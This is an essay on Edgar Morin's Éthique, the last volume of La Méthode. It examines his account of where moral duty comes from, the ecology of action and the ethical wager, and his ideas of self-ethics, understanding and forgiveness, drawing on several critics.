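# Edgar Morin's Éthique (La Méthode, volume 6) and the ethics of acting under uncertainty

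## The book and where it says moral duty comes from

*Éthique* (2004) is the sixth and last volume of *La Méthode* ("The Method"), the main work of the French sociologist and philosopher Edgar Morin (1921–2026). Morin argues that good intentions do not guarantee good results, because people lose control of their actions' effects once other people and events intervene. He asks how individuals, societies and humanity as a whole should behave given this uncertainty. To answer this, he first needs to explain why anyone feels bound to act well, and at least one reviewer thinks his explanation rests on faith.

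### Morin and La Méthode

Morin was nineteen when he went to Toulouse because of the war and worked there for an association of refugee students. He joined the French Communist Party in 1941 and then the Resistance, where he replaced his surname, Nahoum, with Morin. He let his party membership lapse in 1950, and the party expelled him the next year over an article in a weekly it distrusted. In a 1986 talk, which José Luis Solana translated into Spanish as *Mesías, de ningún modo* (2012), Morin described his decade as a communist as a religious experience in an apparently secular world and said he had never stopped going back over it.

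In 1951 he also joined the CNRS, France's national research organisation, where he made his career without a doctorate. His superiors accepted his book on attitudes to death, *L'Homme et la Mort*, in place of a thesis, as he recalled in CNRS Le Journal's *Edgar Morin ou l'éloge de la pensée complexe*. A stay at the Salk Institute in California in 1969–70 introduced him to cybernetics and systems theory, and *La Méthode* grew out of that reading. He died in Paris on 29 May 2026, aged 104.

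The six volumes of *La Méthode* run to about 2,500 pages and cover physical nature (1977), life (1980), knowledge (1986), ideas (1991), humanity (2001) and ethics (2004). Little in the last volume is wholly new. Its central principle is the ecology of action, which holds that once an action enters its environment, it no longer follows the intention of the person who took it. According to *Biography Edgar Morin*, by Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales, this principle already appears in the second volume. The volume's picture of the human being as at once an individual, a member of a society and a member of a species comes from the fifth.

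Sulina in Porto Alegre published a Portuguese translation of *Éthique* in 2005, and Cátedra in Madrid published a Spanish one in 2006. A French paperback, *Éthique* (2006), has a glossary and an index. There seems to be no English edition. Only the first volume of the series is in English, *Method* (1977), which J.L. Roland Bélanger translated in 1992. Much of the detailed commentary is therefore in French, Spanish or Portuguese, and its page numbers follow whichever edition the commentator used.

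### What the book takes for granted

Morin takes the word "complex" from the Latin *complexus*, woven together. He uses "complex thought" to mean a way of knowing that distinguishes things without separating them from one another, from their context or from the person who knows them. In the CNRS interview he illustrates it with a thesis about ministerial staff who stamped pressing files U for urgent, then TU for very urgent, then TTU. Put back in its context, this office anecdote opened a discussion of how time pressure has grown across a whole civilisation.

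The ethics volume constantly uses three of the standard tools of complex thought. One is dialogic, which means holding together two principles that oppose and also need each other. Morin's example is European culture, which he sees as a unity of two rival inheritances, Judaeo-Christian and Graeco-Roman, neither of which has absorbed the other. Morin's dialogic leaves such a conflict in place, unlike Hegel's dialectic, which resolves it at a higher level.

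A recursive loop is a process whose products help to produce it. In a June 2005 lecture, *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, Morin gives society as an example. People produce a society by interacting with one another, and the society gives them the language and culture without which they would not be who they are.

The French word *reliance* means actively joining what has become separated, including people, and not depending on someone. Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales credit it to the Belgian sociologist Marcel Bolle de Bal, who built it on *relier*, to link. Amoa (2008), in *Edgar Morin entre le doute dans la reliance et l'aventure d'une éthique*, finds the idea entirely familiar from West Africa, where pacts between ancestors still bind whole peoples as "joking kin". Morin also wanted a word that would free the idea of a bond from religion. Cortès (2008), in *La Méthode d'Edgar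 Morin*, a speech for the book's launch, quotes him (p. 34 of the French edition) calling the great universal religions "closed reliances", open to everyone in principle, but only on condition of faith in their own revelation.

The book has five parts and two conclusions. The first part is about ethics and thought, and the second is about ethics, science and politics. The other three cover self-ethics, the individual's work on himself or herself; socio-ethics, which concerns individual and society; and anthropo-ethics, the ethics of belonging to one humanity. One conclusion is on evil and the other on good. Lorenzo (2008), who reviewed the Brazilian edition for a public health journal, found the language more colloquial than in the earlier volumes. He thought this was the easiest of Morin's books for a newcomer, but not one of the best.

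### From a felt command to an act of reliance

Morin starts from the experience of duty, which people feel inwardly as a command. Lorenzo calls this starting point Kantian, since it treats ethics as a demand that people impose on themselves. But Kant derived the demand from practical reason alone, while Morin gives it three sources. The first is internal, and Lorenzo equates it with the person's conscience. The second is external and consists of the culture, beliefs and norms of a community. The third is older than humanity, because it belongs to the way living things organise themselves and reaches each person through their genes.

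Stigar (2022), in *Ética e Religiosidade em Edgar Morin*, illustrates each source. For the internal source, he retells the story of a child about to fall into a well, whom anyone, good or bad, would want to save. For the external source, he cites commandments such as "thou shalt not kill." For the inherited source, he gives the example of ants, bees, and mammals that band together to feed and protect their young. He adds that this inheritance determines what those animals do, but humans can disobey it.

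The first illustration shows how hard the sources are to keep apart. The story, which Stigar credits to Confucius but which belongs to his later follower Mencius, describes a reaction that everyone has before thinking. That sounds at least as much like an inheritance as like an individual conscience. This would probably not have troubled Morin, because on his view it would be odd if we could tell which source a given feeling of duty came from. His three sources correspond to individual, society and species, and he treats those as a loop in which each term keeps producing the others. He also holds that a human being is a hundred per cent biological and a hundred per cent cultural.

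Loreto Benítez (2009), in *Reseña de "EL MÉTODO 6. ÉTICA" de Edgar Morin*, reports that for Morin every individual becomes a subject by placing himself or herself at the centre of the world. Morin calls this egocentrism and does not mean it as a reproach, since no living thing could look after itself without it. The subject is governed by two principles. The principle of exclusion gives each person an identity that nobody else can share; it puts the self first and can harden into egoism. The principle of inclusion places the "I" within a "we" and can develop into altruism. The relation between them is dialogic, in that everyone lives both for himself or herself and for others, and the two tendencies compete and complete each other throughout life. An adequate ethics, Morin writes (pp. 22–23 of the Spanish edition), has to recognise both that egocentrism is vital and that altruism is a basic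 human potential.

Inclusion has its own dangers, although Lorenzo's summary leans toward treating it as the good principle and exclusion as the bad one. Every "we" leaves somebody out, as Morin recognizes. In his history of morals, as Loreto Benítez retells it, archaic societies spelled out their sense of community in prescriptions, taboos and the myth of a common ancestor. An ethic for all human beings came much later, and it still conflicts with the ethic of the closed group. Love can be dangerous too. In an earlier volume, Morin wrote that people had lavished love on gods, idols and ideas, and that it had come back to them as intolerance and terror. Inclusion explains why people can care about others at all, but not which others they care about or at whose expense.

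Morin thinks that all three sources are in trouble. In secular societies, norms have lost the force that religion once gave them. Individualism freed people from the pressure of the community and made them responsible for their own conduct, but it also made them more egocentric. Specialists and officials each handle a fragment of a task, so nobody feels responsible for the whole. According to a description that Amoa quotes without giving its origin, Morin gives up the classical claim to give morality a foundation and tries to regenerate its sources in life, in society and in the individual.

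He does this through the idea of reliance. He holds that a moral act is an individual act that reconnects its author with another person, a community, a society and, at the widest, the human species. Someone who pulls a stranger's child from a well acts alone and by choice, and by acting joins a "we" that did not exist before. The definition is attractive because it lets one act draw on conscience, custom and biological inheritance without anyone having to decide which is fundamental.

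### Lorenzo's objection

Morin's moral psychology has some biology behind it, and the mechanism is at least partly known, since natural selection can favour animals that help their relatives. But Morin looks further back than biology and says that ethics must return to its cosmic sources. In Loreto Benítez's account, a cosmic reliance reaches human beings through the bonds of biological life and then through specifically human ones, where it appears as solidarity, fraternity and friendship. Love is its highest form. In the 2005 lecture, Morin describes the physical side of this idea. A principle of dispersion and a contrary principle of bonding and organisation have both been at work since the birth of the universe. The principle of bonding and organisation produced nuclei, atoms, stars, molecules and life.

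Lorenzo objects to Morin's move from the cosmos to the human mind. He writes that Morin treats explosions in stars, colliding particles and electromagnetic interactions as forces of destruction or renewal and places the same forces in the human mind, but never demonstrates how these principles "descend from the stars" and occupy minds. Lorenzo finds the proposal poetic and likeable, but concludes that it falls back on truths of faith.

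Morin's reply in the 1986 talk seems relevant. He says that he in no way deduces an ethics or a politics from knowledge, and that in this respect he is "absolutely classical", but he sees a deep relation between knowledge and both of them. Solana published the translation because he thought critics were attributing to Morin claims that Morin had never made. The talk is eighteen years older than *Éthique*, so by itself it proves nothing about the book. But the back cover of the 2004 edition, which Amoa quotes, gives the same position, that duty cannot be deduced from knowledge but still needs it. Loreto Benítez finds this position in the text as well.

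This denial clears Morin of the charge that he derives what people ought to do from what the universe is like. Lorenzo's objection is about mechanism. He asks how forces that act on matter also come to act in minds, and Morin still owes an explanation if he maintains that the same forces operate in both. But the denial does limit how far the objection reaches, because if duty never followed from the cosmology, a gap in the cosmology cannot undermine duty.

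Morin's best resource for trying to fill this gap is emergence, the idea that an organised whole has properties that its parts lack and that nobody could have deduced from them. Water has properties that neither hydrogen nor oxygen has, and in the 2005 lecture Morin says that mind emerges in the same way from the relation between brain and culture. On this view, the bonds between people need not come from the physical cosmos, because new kinds of bond appear as matter organises itself into living things and living things into societies. This seems to me a respectable answer, but it weakens the claim that ethics has a cosmic source. If the bonds between people are irreducible to the bonds between particles, we can learn nothing about the former from the physics of the latter. "Reliance" is then one word for several things that resemble each other, and the cosmic source of ethics is an analogy.

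A further difficulty, which Lorenzo does not raise, is that dispersion is as cosmic as bonding. In the lecture Morin says that the universe seems to tend towards a general dispersion, so if we could derive a duty from physics, it would hardly be solidarity. His preference for bonding has to come from somewhere else, and he is open about its source. He told CNRS Le Journal that his faith is in fraternity and love, knowing that they may not win. Near the end of the book he writes that "Ethical faith is love" (p. 231), and adds that it is a duty to save rationality at the heart of love. He also grants that duty has a mystical element, which may come from the religious origins of ethics.

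Morin and Lorenzo both accept the word "faith" but disagree about what the faith is in. Most moral theories need, at some point, a commitment to a value that no fact can prove, so this is not a particular problem for Morin. But the belief that the same force joins atoms and friends is a claim about the world, and on that point Lorenzo is right, despite Morin's denial. Stigar goes further and finds a religious perspective in the work as a whole. He repeats Lorenzo's remark that duty in Morin appears to come from a transcendent reality, but leaves out the criticism. His reading is hard to reconcile with the CNRS interview, in which Morin described himself as a radical unbeliever.

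The part of the account that survives, the three sources and the divided subject, explains why people feel obliged but gives much less help when obligations conflict. Morin's own example is France at the end of the twentieth century, where an ethic of women's rights prevailed over both society's claim to protect its birth rate and an ethic of unconditional respect for life. The individual, society and the living species each had a duty on their side, and a legislator who knew the origin of all three would still not have known which to prefer. Lorenzo would settle such conflicts by open argument among everyone affected, and he complains that Morin's dialogic goes on inside a single head. Morin turns instead to Pascal's maxim, "work at thinking well". He expects that thinking will help people see what they are choosing between and what their choice may turn into once they have acted on it,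 though he does not expect it to produce the duty.

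## Why actions escape their authors, and the ethical wager

Meissonier (2023), in *Edgar Morin*, quotes the definition of the ecology of action from page 46 of the French edition of *Éthique*. In this definition, every action increasingly escapes its author's will as it enters the "inter-retro-actions" of the environment where it takes place. It may fail, drift off course or take on a different meaning. "Inter-retro-actions" means that people respond to the action and to one another's responses, and some of those responses come back to the person who acted. "Ecology" here means studying an action in its surroundings, not protecting nature in particular.

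### Where the principle came from

Meissonier traces the idea to the historian Georges Lefebvre, whose lectures on the French Revolution Morin attended at the Sorbonne at the start of the war. Morin noticed how often decisions had led to the opposite of what the people making them wanted. In one of the book's examples, as Loreto Benítez retells it, the French aristocracy tried to recover its privileges in 1789 and set off the revolution instead.

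The name dates from 1980. Morin returned to the idea in *Introduction à la pensée complexe* (1990), which has consecutive sections titled "Action is also a wager" and "Action escapes our intentions". His fullest short account is in *Les sept savoirs nécessaires à l'éducation du futur* (1999), written for UNESCO and published in English as *Seven complex lessons in education for the future* (2001). In the 2005 lecture he called the principle "central" and said it had universal value, using nuclear physics as his example.

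Morin wrote in the 1999 UNESCO text that an action escapes its author's will when it enters its environment. In *Éthique* (2004), he changed the wording slightly, so that the action escapes "more and more" as it enters. This makes the loss of control a matter of degree, which is much easier to defend.

### From intention to wager

An action sets off responses that the person acting does not control. These can make the action fail, divert it or turn it against that person, so good intentions do not guarantee good results. People still have to act, and Morin insists in the UNESCO text that the ecology of action is not an invitation to inaction. The obvious reason is that doing nothing has effects too. A decision is therefore a wager, a choice made for the sake of a value while knowing that the outcome is uncertain. Because a wager can go wrong later, the person making it also needs a strategy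 for what comes next.

Few people deny that good intentions can end badly, and Morin cites the saying that hell is full of them. He adds that bad or selfish intentions can end well, and names three forerunners of this idea: Mandeville's fable of the bees, Adam Smith's invisible hand and Hegel's cunning of reason. According to Loreto Benítez, he also makes the stronger claim that a moral intention takes on meaning only in the result of the act.

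That claim is hard to reconcile with the rest. If results give an intention its meaning, and nobody controls results, then a person's moral standing depends largely on luck. The UNESCO text gives the example of General Franco, who installed Juan Carlos as his successor to consolidate an authoritarian regime. The king then did much to lead Spain to democracy. Nobody gives Franco moral credit for this, which suggests that intentions count for something whatever the results. Morin would agree, since he wants to consider intention and result together, as both antagonistic and complementary, but he does not say how much weight each should have.

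### Three loops and a limit on prediction

In the UNESCO text, Morin lists four principles of the ecology of action, three of them presented as loops. The fourth is evidently the limit on long-term prediction. In the book he treats only two ideas as principles. Fantoni (2020) quotes both in *Resignificación politica*, from page 47 of the edition she used. One is that an action's effects depend on the conditions of its environment as well as on its author's intentions. The other is that people can estimate an action's short-term effects but not its long-term ones.

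In Morin's loop of risk and precaution, anyone who acts in an uncertain environment needs both to take risks and to guard against them. These needs conflict, and Morin wants people to connect them without pretending the conflict is gone.

Ends and means act on each other in a loop. Morin thinks that ignoble means used for a noble end will almost inevitably pervert the end and finally replace it. His example is the Cheka, the Bolsheviks' political police, which perverted the socialist project and then, as the GPU, the NKVD and the KGB, became a power whose purpose was to perpetuate itself. He allows trickery, lies and force in a just cause, provided that they are exceptional and temporary. His own life illustrates this exception. Meissonier reports that Morin's work in the Resistance included making false papers and ration cards, and that he escaped forced labour in Germany under a false name.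 Those forgeries were no longer needed once the Occupation ended, whereas nothing obliged the Cheka to stop.

Morin argues that decent actions can miss their aim, and that wicked ones sometimes have happy results because of the reactions they provoke. According to Loreto Benítez, Morin counts this against both main traditions of moral theory. Rule-based ethics favours means and goal-based ethics subordinates them to ends, but neither allows for how means and ends change each other.

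The loop between action and context is the ecology of action, described in almost the same words as the later definition. Morin adds that people must follow an action as it unfolds, try to correct it while there is time, and sometimes destroy it, as NASA does when it blows up a rocket that has veered off course.

Morin again uses 1789 to illustrate the limit on prediction. Nobody foresaw the Terror, the Empire or the return of the Bourbons, and he extends the chain of unforeseen consequences as far as October 1917. This stretches the word "consequence", because thousands of people made their own decisions between those dates, and what Lenin did cannot be attributed to the deputies of 1789. The example does show that nobody in 1789 could have taken 1917 into account. But if distant effects are unforeseeable, they give no reason to prefer one option to another, and people have to decide by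 the effects they can partly foresee. The principle is most useful in the medium term, when an action has begun to drift from its aim but someone can still intervene.

### Duties that conflict and duties that deceive

Uncertainty also exists within duty, before anyone has acted. Loreto Benítez reports that Morin contrasts a simple morality, which sorts everything into good or bad, with a complex ethics, in which a good may contain an evil and a just act may contain an injustice. Kant's test, to act only on a maxim that one could will as a universal law, seems secure in itself to Morin, but he objects that good and evil are not always evident and are sometimes falsely evident. For example, the duties to tell the truth and to shelter the hunted both look universal, but they conflict when the police come to the door looking for the person being sheltered.

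Morin does not rank such duties. He thinks people have to bear the contradiction and act within it. In one of his examples, responsibility for a community may require someone to fight to the death, while the duty to understand others forbids treating the enemy as vermin. A person can just about meet both demands, because one concerns what the fighter does and the other how the fighter regards the enemy. But sheltering the fugitive means lying to the police, and Morin's advice to hold both demands together does not help anyone decide what to say to them.

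He also warns against ethical illusion, in which people feel certain that they are doing good because they are deceiving themselves. Jonas Jorge da Silva (2013), reporting on a seminar about the book in Curitiba, Brazil, mentions repeated lies to oneself and selective memory. Morin knew this from experience. Meissonier quotes his recollection that in the early 1940s he saw communism as the only way to universal fraternity and attributed Stalinist barbarity to the barbarity of the age. The illusion was hard to detect because he was sincere and fraternity was a good value.

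Silva lists the book's remedies as studying the context, knowing the ecology of action, admitting uncertainties and illusions, examining oneself, choosing after reflection, and remembering that the choice is a wager. Self-examination probably matters most, because strategy depends on it. Someone who revises a plan as news arrives has to recognise bad news, which self-deception makes harder.

### Revolutions, reforms and votes

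Morin's main political case is the Russian Revolution. In the UNESCO text, he asks who in 1916 expected the Russian army to fall apart and a small, marginal Marxist party to start a communist revolution against its own doctrine. The result was a dictatorship over the proletariat instead of a dictatorship of the proletariat. He adds that social democrats, who chose reform, also got a result quite different from their goal.

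October 1917 is a weaker example of escape than it looks. The Bolsheviks founded the Cheka within weeks of taking power and dissolved an elected assembly soon afterwards. Civil war and isolation pushed them further, but much of what went wrong was their own doing. The loop of ends and means explains this better than the idea that their environment diverted their actions.

Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms fit the principle more closely. Morin does not name him in the chapter on uncertainty, but he writes there that deviance can appear at the top of a despotic state, in the mind of "a new secretary general", and he almost certainly means Gorbachev. Gorbachev set out in 1985 to revive the Soviet system. He allowed criticism and contested elections, and people used both for their own purposes, including national independence. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed. His means were fairly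 mild, and several of his measures worked in themselves, but he lost control of how others used them.

Two French votes are smaller examples and easier to examine. In April 1997 President Jacques Chirac dissolved the National Assembly a year early to secure a fresh majority. The left won, and he had to share power with a Socialist prime minister for five years. In 2005, a few months after *Éthique* came out, he put the European constitutional treaty to a referendum, although he could have asked parliament to ratify it. About 55 per cent voted no. Polls had favoured him when he made each decision.

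Both decisions came back at Chirac like the boomerang in Morin's account. But any vote can be lost, so he had misjudged an ordinary risk. The ecology of action helps more to explain how he lost, because many voters used the ballot to judge his government, which was not the question he had asked. This is a diversion of meaning in Morin's sense, and a cautious adviser could have warned him about it.

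### Pericles and the virtue of prudence

In the UNESCO text, Morin illustrates the union of risk and precaution with the Athenian statesman Pericles, as Thucydides reports him. Pericles boasts that Athenians can be extremely bold yet undertake nothing without mature reflection, whereas other people are bold out of ignorance and hesitate once they reflect. Loreto Benítez identifies boldness and precaution among the contradictions that Morin, in the book, wants people to accept dialogically.

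Lorenzo, who works in preventive medicine, takes up only half of this. He reads the ecology of action as an invitation to develop the virtue of prudence and to apply the precautionary principle when analysing circumstances. Prudence belongs in Morin's account, and in public health it may well deserve the greater weight. But Morin treats precaution as one of two opposing necessities. A health official who delays a vaccine until no doubt remains is also gambling, because people who catch the disease in the meantime may die.

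Pericles is a riskier model than Morin suggests. He made the speech at the end of the first year of the war with Sparta. His plan was both bold and considered: abandon the countryside, bring its people inside the city walls and rely on the fleet. The following year, plague broke out in the overcrowded city. It killed a large part of the population and, in 429 BC, probably Pericles too. Combining boldness with reflection is a good way to make a decision, but it did not protect the Athenians from the ecology of action.

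### What Morin adds to Merton

The American sociologist Robert Merton had covered much of this subject in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He gave five reasons why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. They may lack knowledge, or reason wrongly, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they ignore other effects, or feel that their values require the act whatever the result. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. In Merton's example, Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent that misery.

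Merton is better at diagnosing bad decisions, since someone who has just made one can go through his list and find out whether more information would have helped. Morin extends Merton's last reason from published forecasts to all actions, since any action changes the situation its author had counted on. He also asks what people ought to do about this, a question Merton did not take up.

In the UNESCO text, Morin lists three types of unsuspected consequence, which he borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman. An action may have a perverse effect that outweighs the hoped-for benefit, it may change nothing, or it may endanger earlier gains. But in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Hirschman had collected these as the stock arguments of people who oppose reform, and he warned that they use them too readily. A conservative could use Morin's version of the list to object to any reform. The wager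 is Morin's way of avoiding that conclusion.

### Does every action escape?

Most actions have roughly the effects their authors want, as when a pharmacist fills a prescription or a driver brakes at a red light. Morin draws his cases from wars and revolutions, which historians study partly because they did not go as planned, so these cases cannot support a general rule about action.

Some large, slow undertakings also achieve their aims. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, the year Morin published his concept of the ecology of action, after a campaign that spanned dozens of countries and continued through several wars. Some distant effects are easier to predict than near ones. A government that cuts smoking can expect fewer lung cancers in thirty years, but it may be unable to predict whether it will win the next election.

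Morin concedes more of this than his formula suggests. In the UNESCO text he accepts that economic and social forces partly determine history, and that people can be certain about things they can isolate in a closed frame, such as the periodic table. *La ética de la incertidumbre en las ciencias sociales* (2006), a Mexico City lecture that relies largely on him, distinguishes this position from the postmodern denial that society has any structures. The best version of the principle is that control weakens with time and with the number of people who are free to respond. This version fits the "more and more" of 2004 and is more modest than Morin's usual claim.

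The smallpox campaign also supports Morin, because its organisers succeeded by using what he calls strategy. They began with mass vaccination, found that they could stop outbreaks by tracing cases and vaccinating the people around them, and changed their method.

### A wager without odds

Morin takes the word "wager" from Pascal, who argued that it is rational to bet on God's existence. If p is the probability that God exists, and c is the finite loss from living as a believer if he does not, the expected value of belief is p × ∞ − (1 − p) × c. The infinite reward makes this value infinite for any p above zero, so Pascal's argument barely depends on the odds.

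Unlike Pascal's wager, Morin's wagers offer no infinite prize. Fraternity and justice matter enormously, but people may defend several courses of action as serving them, and the one chosen may destroy the value it was meant to serve. Morin also gives no odds. Lenin, for example, also staked everything on a value under uncertainty, so the idea of a wager cannot by itself tell anyone which bet to make.

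Morin has reasons for not estimating probabilities. In the UNESCO text he argues that nobody can write an algorithm to find the best answer to a human problem, because the search would exceed any available means and might even produce the worst result. He also cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem as proof that individual interests cannot add up to a collective one. Arrow's result is narrower: no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. People can still make rough estimates without an algorithm, such as how likely Chirac was to lose.

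His best reply is that the wager describes the state of mind in which people should decide, while strategy guides their actions. Fantoni distinguishes a strategy from a programme, which is a set of instructions, fixed in advance, that triggers a defined sequence of actions. A strategy begins with a decision, then forms, breaks down and re-forms as events unfold, using chance where it can. The two can combine, since a strategy may include routine sequences. Morin told CNRS Le Journal that he could not have written *La Méthode* by following a plan, because in complex thought the strategy may change at any moment.

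This implies a rule for choosing, although Morin does not put it in these terms. Other things being equal, people should prefer an action that they can still correct or cancel, and should decide beforehand what would make them do so. People can use this rule to compare wagers without knowing the odds. It counts heavily against seizing power with no intention of giving it back, and somewhat against dissolving a parliament, which a president cannot undo. When every option is irreversible, as it was for many people in occupied France, the rule does not help, and people have only their values and their best guess about the consequences to guide them.

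### Putting the principle to work

Lorenzo complains of a gap between the aim of Morin's ethics and the practical means Morin proposes for reaching it. Other writers have tried to fill that gap. In *L'Intelligence de l'Action appelle l'exercice de la Pensée Complexe*, the French systems theorist Jean-Louis Le Moigne (2009) applies the ecology of action to the governance of organisations of every size. He combines Morin's account of what happens to an action once it is in the world with the American economist Herbert Simon's account of how people work out what to do.

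Le Moigne turns the combination into working principles. People who model a situation should state the model's purpose openly, ask what a thing does in its context before asking what it consists of, and keep revising the model as they reason with it. He borrows Simon's comparison of reasoning to exploring a maze. The explorer feels the way forward, remembers the route, turns back at dead ends and stops on reaching a room that is good enough. This approach suits Morin's doubts about finding the best answer, and "good enough" is a standard that managers can use. But a maze doesn't change while someone explores it, whereas in the cases that worry Morin, other people are changing the situation and it may no longer be possible to turn back.

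Fantoni looks for a method in the work of Carlos Matus, a Chilean economist who was a minister under Salvador Allende. Matus objected that classical planners ignore every actor except the state. In his situational planning, governments accept that they cannot know the future, so they prepare several scenarios and keep the plan flexible. This comes closest to a procedure that an official could follow, although Fantoni's case for combining it with Morin's ideas rests only on their conceptual fit.

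Nourrit (2024), in *Agir en écologue de l'action*, applies the principle to climate and biodiversity. She wants universities to teach students how complex systems behave, including feedback, sensitivity to small differences and the limits of prediction, so that they can become "ecologists of action". She says she is less concerned with proposing concrete measures than with the changes in thinking that such measures require. This is close to Morin's own priority, but a critic like Lorenzo would still want practical guidance.

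## Self-ethics, socio-ethics, anthropo-ethics and the ethics of understanding

Most of the practical guidance in *Éthique* is in its parts on self-ethics (*auto-éthique*), socio-ethics (*socio-éthique*) and anthropo-ethics (*anthropo-éthique*). Self-ethics involves self-examination and self-criticism. It includes the ethics of understanding, according to which people should understand others before condemning them. Socio-ethics is mainly about the solidarity, responsibility and democracy that link individuals to their society. Under anthropo-ethics, people should see themselves as members of one humanity with a shared fate on Earth.

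Morin argues that socio-ethics and anthropo-ethics must "today" pass through self-ethics, because both need personal awareness and decision (p. 100 of the Spanish edition, quoted in Domínguez Bustillos, 2023, *El Concepto del Perdón en la Ética de Edgar Morin*). The word "today" matters because people who share one religion can mostly follow its commands, whereas Morin writes for people who have lost that certainty and no longer know where history is heading. Yet society comes first in another sense, since, as Lorenzo points out, people live in a community and a culture before they can examine themselves. Here again, individual and society form a recursive loop.

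Without anthropo-ethics, self-ethics and socio-ethics can serve a bad cause. Members of a criminal gang are loyal to one another, and when they examine their consciences, they may consider only that loyalty. Recognizing that outsiders are human too gives them another standard for judging their conduct. But this recognition achieves little until individuals act on it, and they need laws and institutions to act on a large scale.

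### Self-deception and moraline

Morin thinks everyone's central ethical problem is their own inner barbarism. Loreto Benítez reports that he prescribes a "psychic culture", which is harder and more necessary than physical culture. Self-examination means watching oneself closely enough to notice one's egocentrism and weaknesses, a task Morin thinks modern people leave too much to psychiatrists and psychoanalysts. Self-criticism means reviewing one's conduct and thoughts to find the tricks that made them look better than they were.

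Morin describes a machine in the brain that never stops declaring its owner innocent and putting up statues to him (p. 105). Daily and public life are full of self-justifications that collide blindly. Cortès picks out Morin's example of Victor Kravchenko, a Soviet official who defected in 1944 and described Stalin's terror in *I Chose Freedom*. Right-thinking Western intellectuals turned on him. A communist weekly in Paris called him a fraud, and he won a libel case against it in 1949. His critics had the information, but accepting it would have meant admitting that they had defended a tyranny, and it was easier to decide that he was lying.

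In self-criticism, the person looking for the deception is also the one deceived. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross tested something close to this problem in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). People who had rated themselves above their peers still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading a description of the bias behind such ratings. Morin partly allows for this, since he wants people to take in how others see them, although others cannot do the self-examination for them. The experiment suggests that he should have given other people's views more weight.

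People who skip this work often judge others instead. Morin calls this moraline, a word he takes from Nietzsche, and distinguishes two kinds that reinforce each other (p. 63). In moraline of indignation, people mistake their anger for morality and dismiss someone without reflection. In moraline of reduction, they judge someone's whole life by the worst thing he has done or believed, so that they regard anyone who was a fascist in his youth as a fascist for life, and a former Stalinist as still a Stalinist. Morin, a former communist, had a personal interest in rejecting such judgments, but he rejects them for former fascists too.

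Nietzsche would probably have disliked Morin's use of the word "moraline". In *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche called for a virtue free of moraline, and in the same section he called active pity for the weak more harmful than any vice. Morin opposes moraline for the sake of understanding, magnanimity and forgiveness. Cortès enjoyed his pun on ethnic cleansing, "ethical cleansing", but approved of such cleansing only when people direct it at their own xenophobia and intolerance.

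Cruz, Bigliardi and Minasi (2014), who work in environmental education in Brazil, make a Marxist argument in *Antinomias do conceito de autoética, de Edgar Morin* that self-ethics is the wrong place to start. In their view, Morin mistakes the selfishness that capitalism produces for human nature, and reforming oneself does not change the social relations that prevent a universal ethics. Their point about human nature fails because Morin attributes egocentrism to every living thing, down to single cells, as Sistherenn (2023) explains in *Relação entre sujeito, ética e educação no pensamento de Edgar Morin*. Their point about reform is harder to answer, since workers who have understood their own egocentrism still work on the same terms as before. Morin also gives self-ethics more than fifty pages in the Brazilian edition, but socio-ethics only nine.

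### Understanding and forgiving

In his books on education, Morin distinguishes intellectual understanding, which an explanation can give, from human understanding, which requires identifying with someone. Sistherenn quotes his example of a child in tears. An adult understands the child by recognising himself or herself in the child, not by measuring how salty the tears are.

*Éthique* distinguishes three kinds of understanding instead of two (pp. 124–126 of the Spanish edition). Objective understanding gathers facts and causes, much like intellectual understanding. Subjective understanding grasps what another person feels and wants, through projection and identification. Complex understanding combines them and places the person in context. Without this combination, someone may know the facts but treat a person as a case, or sympathize but miss the causes.

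Egocentrism gets in the way of understanding others. Morin thinks it affects intellectuals worst because they have swollen egos and want glory, even though they ought to be good at understanding. Ethnocentrism has the same effect in groups, whose members judge everyone else's customs by their own. Hatred and contempt make this worse, and Morin describes how people who hate or despise someone turn that person into a dog, a pig or excrement (p. 113). Reducing a person to one trait or act is another obstacle, and Morin considers this mistake worse in ethics than in science.

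Morin finds evidence in the cinema that people can be more understanding. Audiences love Chaplin's tramp, whom they would despise in the street, and pity convicts whom they would otherwise see only as criminals. He concludes that everyone has a capacity for understanding and that education should develop it. But liking the tramp is easier for a film audience, which knows his story and risks nothing, than for a passer-by, who may have to give him money.

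Identification can also mislead. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley report 25 experiments on whether people judge others more accurately after imagining their point of view. They found no consistent improvement, but talking to the other person did improve accuracy.

Morin writes that "understanding the murderer does not mean tolerating the crime he commits" (p. 121 of the Brazilian edition). To understand the murderer is to see that he is more than his crime, without judging the crime any less bad. This differs from excusing him, which reduces the blame by showing that he could not help it or that the act was less bad than it looked. Morin wants to avoid both a sociology that explains crimes so completely that nobody is responsible and a moralism that treats every offender as fully aware and free. He calls this a paradox of responsibility and irresponsibility,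 but does not say how much responsibility is left, which a court has to decide.

Forgiveness becomes possible once the offender is seen as more than the author of the crime. For Morin, forgiveness is an ethical wager that the offender can change. He refuses to make repentance a condition, since forgiveness may itself bring it about. Domínguez Bustillos compares this view with those of the psychoanalyst Julia Kristeva and the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Kristeva requires repentance because it creates a bond that holds the offender to certain limits. Derrida thinks that forgiveness with any purpose, even reconciliation, is no longer pure. Morin requires nothing in advance but hopes forgiveness will have a result, even a political one.

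This is the most practical of the three positions, but the wager can fail. Morin takes an example from Victor Hugo's novel *Ninety-Three*, in which a poor man saves a royalist leader, who then has three women shot. The poor man asks whether a good action can be a bad one. The royalist later gives up his escape to rescue three children from a fire. The poor man could not have foreseen either event.

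Morin also sets limits to forgiveness. He finds it unthinkable when someone has tortured and murdered a child, though he finds punishment derisory too. Sometimes there is no clear culprit. Morin attributes the harm in the contaminated-blood affair to the combined blindness of many specialists following routine. He almost certainly means the French scandal of the 1980s, in which haemophiliacs received blood products carrying HIV.

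Morin would not ask victims to begin by forgiving, but he would like to convince them that they do not need punishment. Memory is what matters to him, and he writes that ten years in prison for Maurice Papon, an official who helped to deport Jews from Bordeaux, would not strengthen the memory of Auschwitz (p. 145 of the Spanish edition). He may be right about the prison sentence, but Papon's six-month trial in 1997–98 put the French state's part in the deportations before the public, and France is unlikely to have held the trial without the prospect of punishment.

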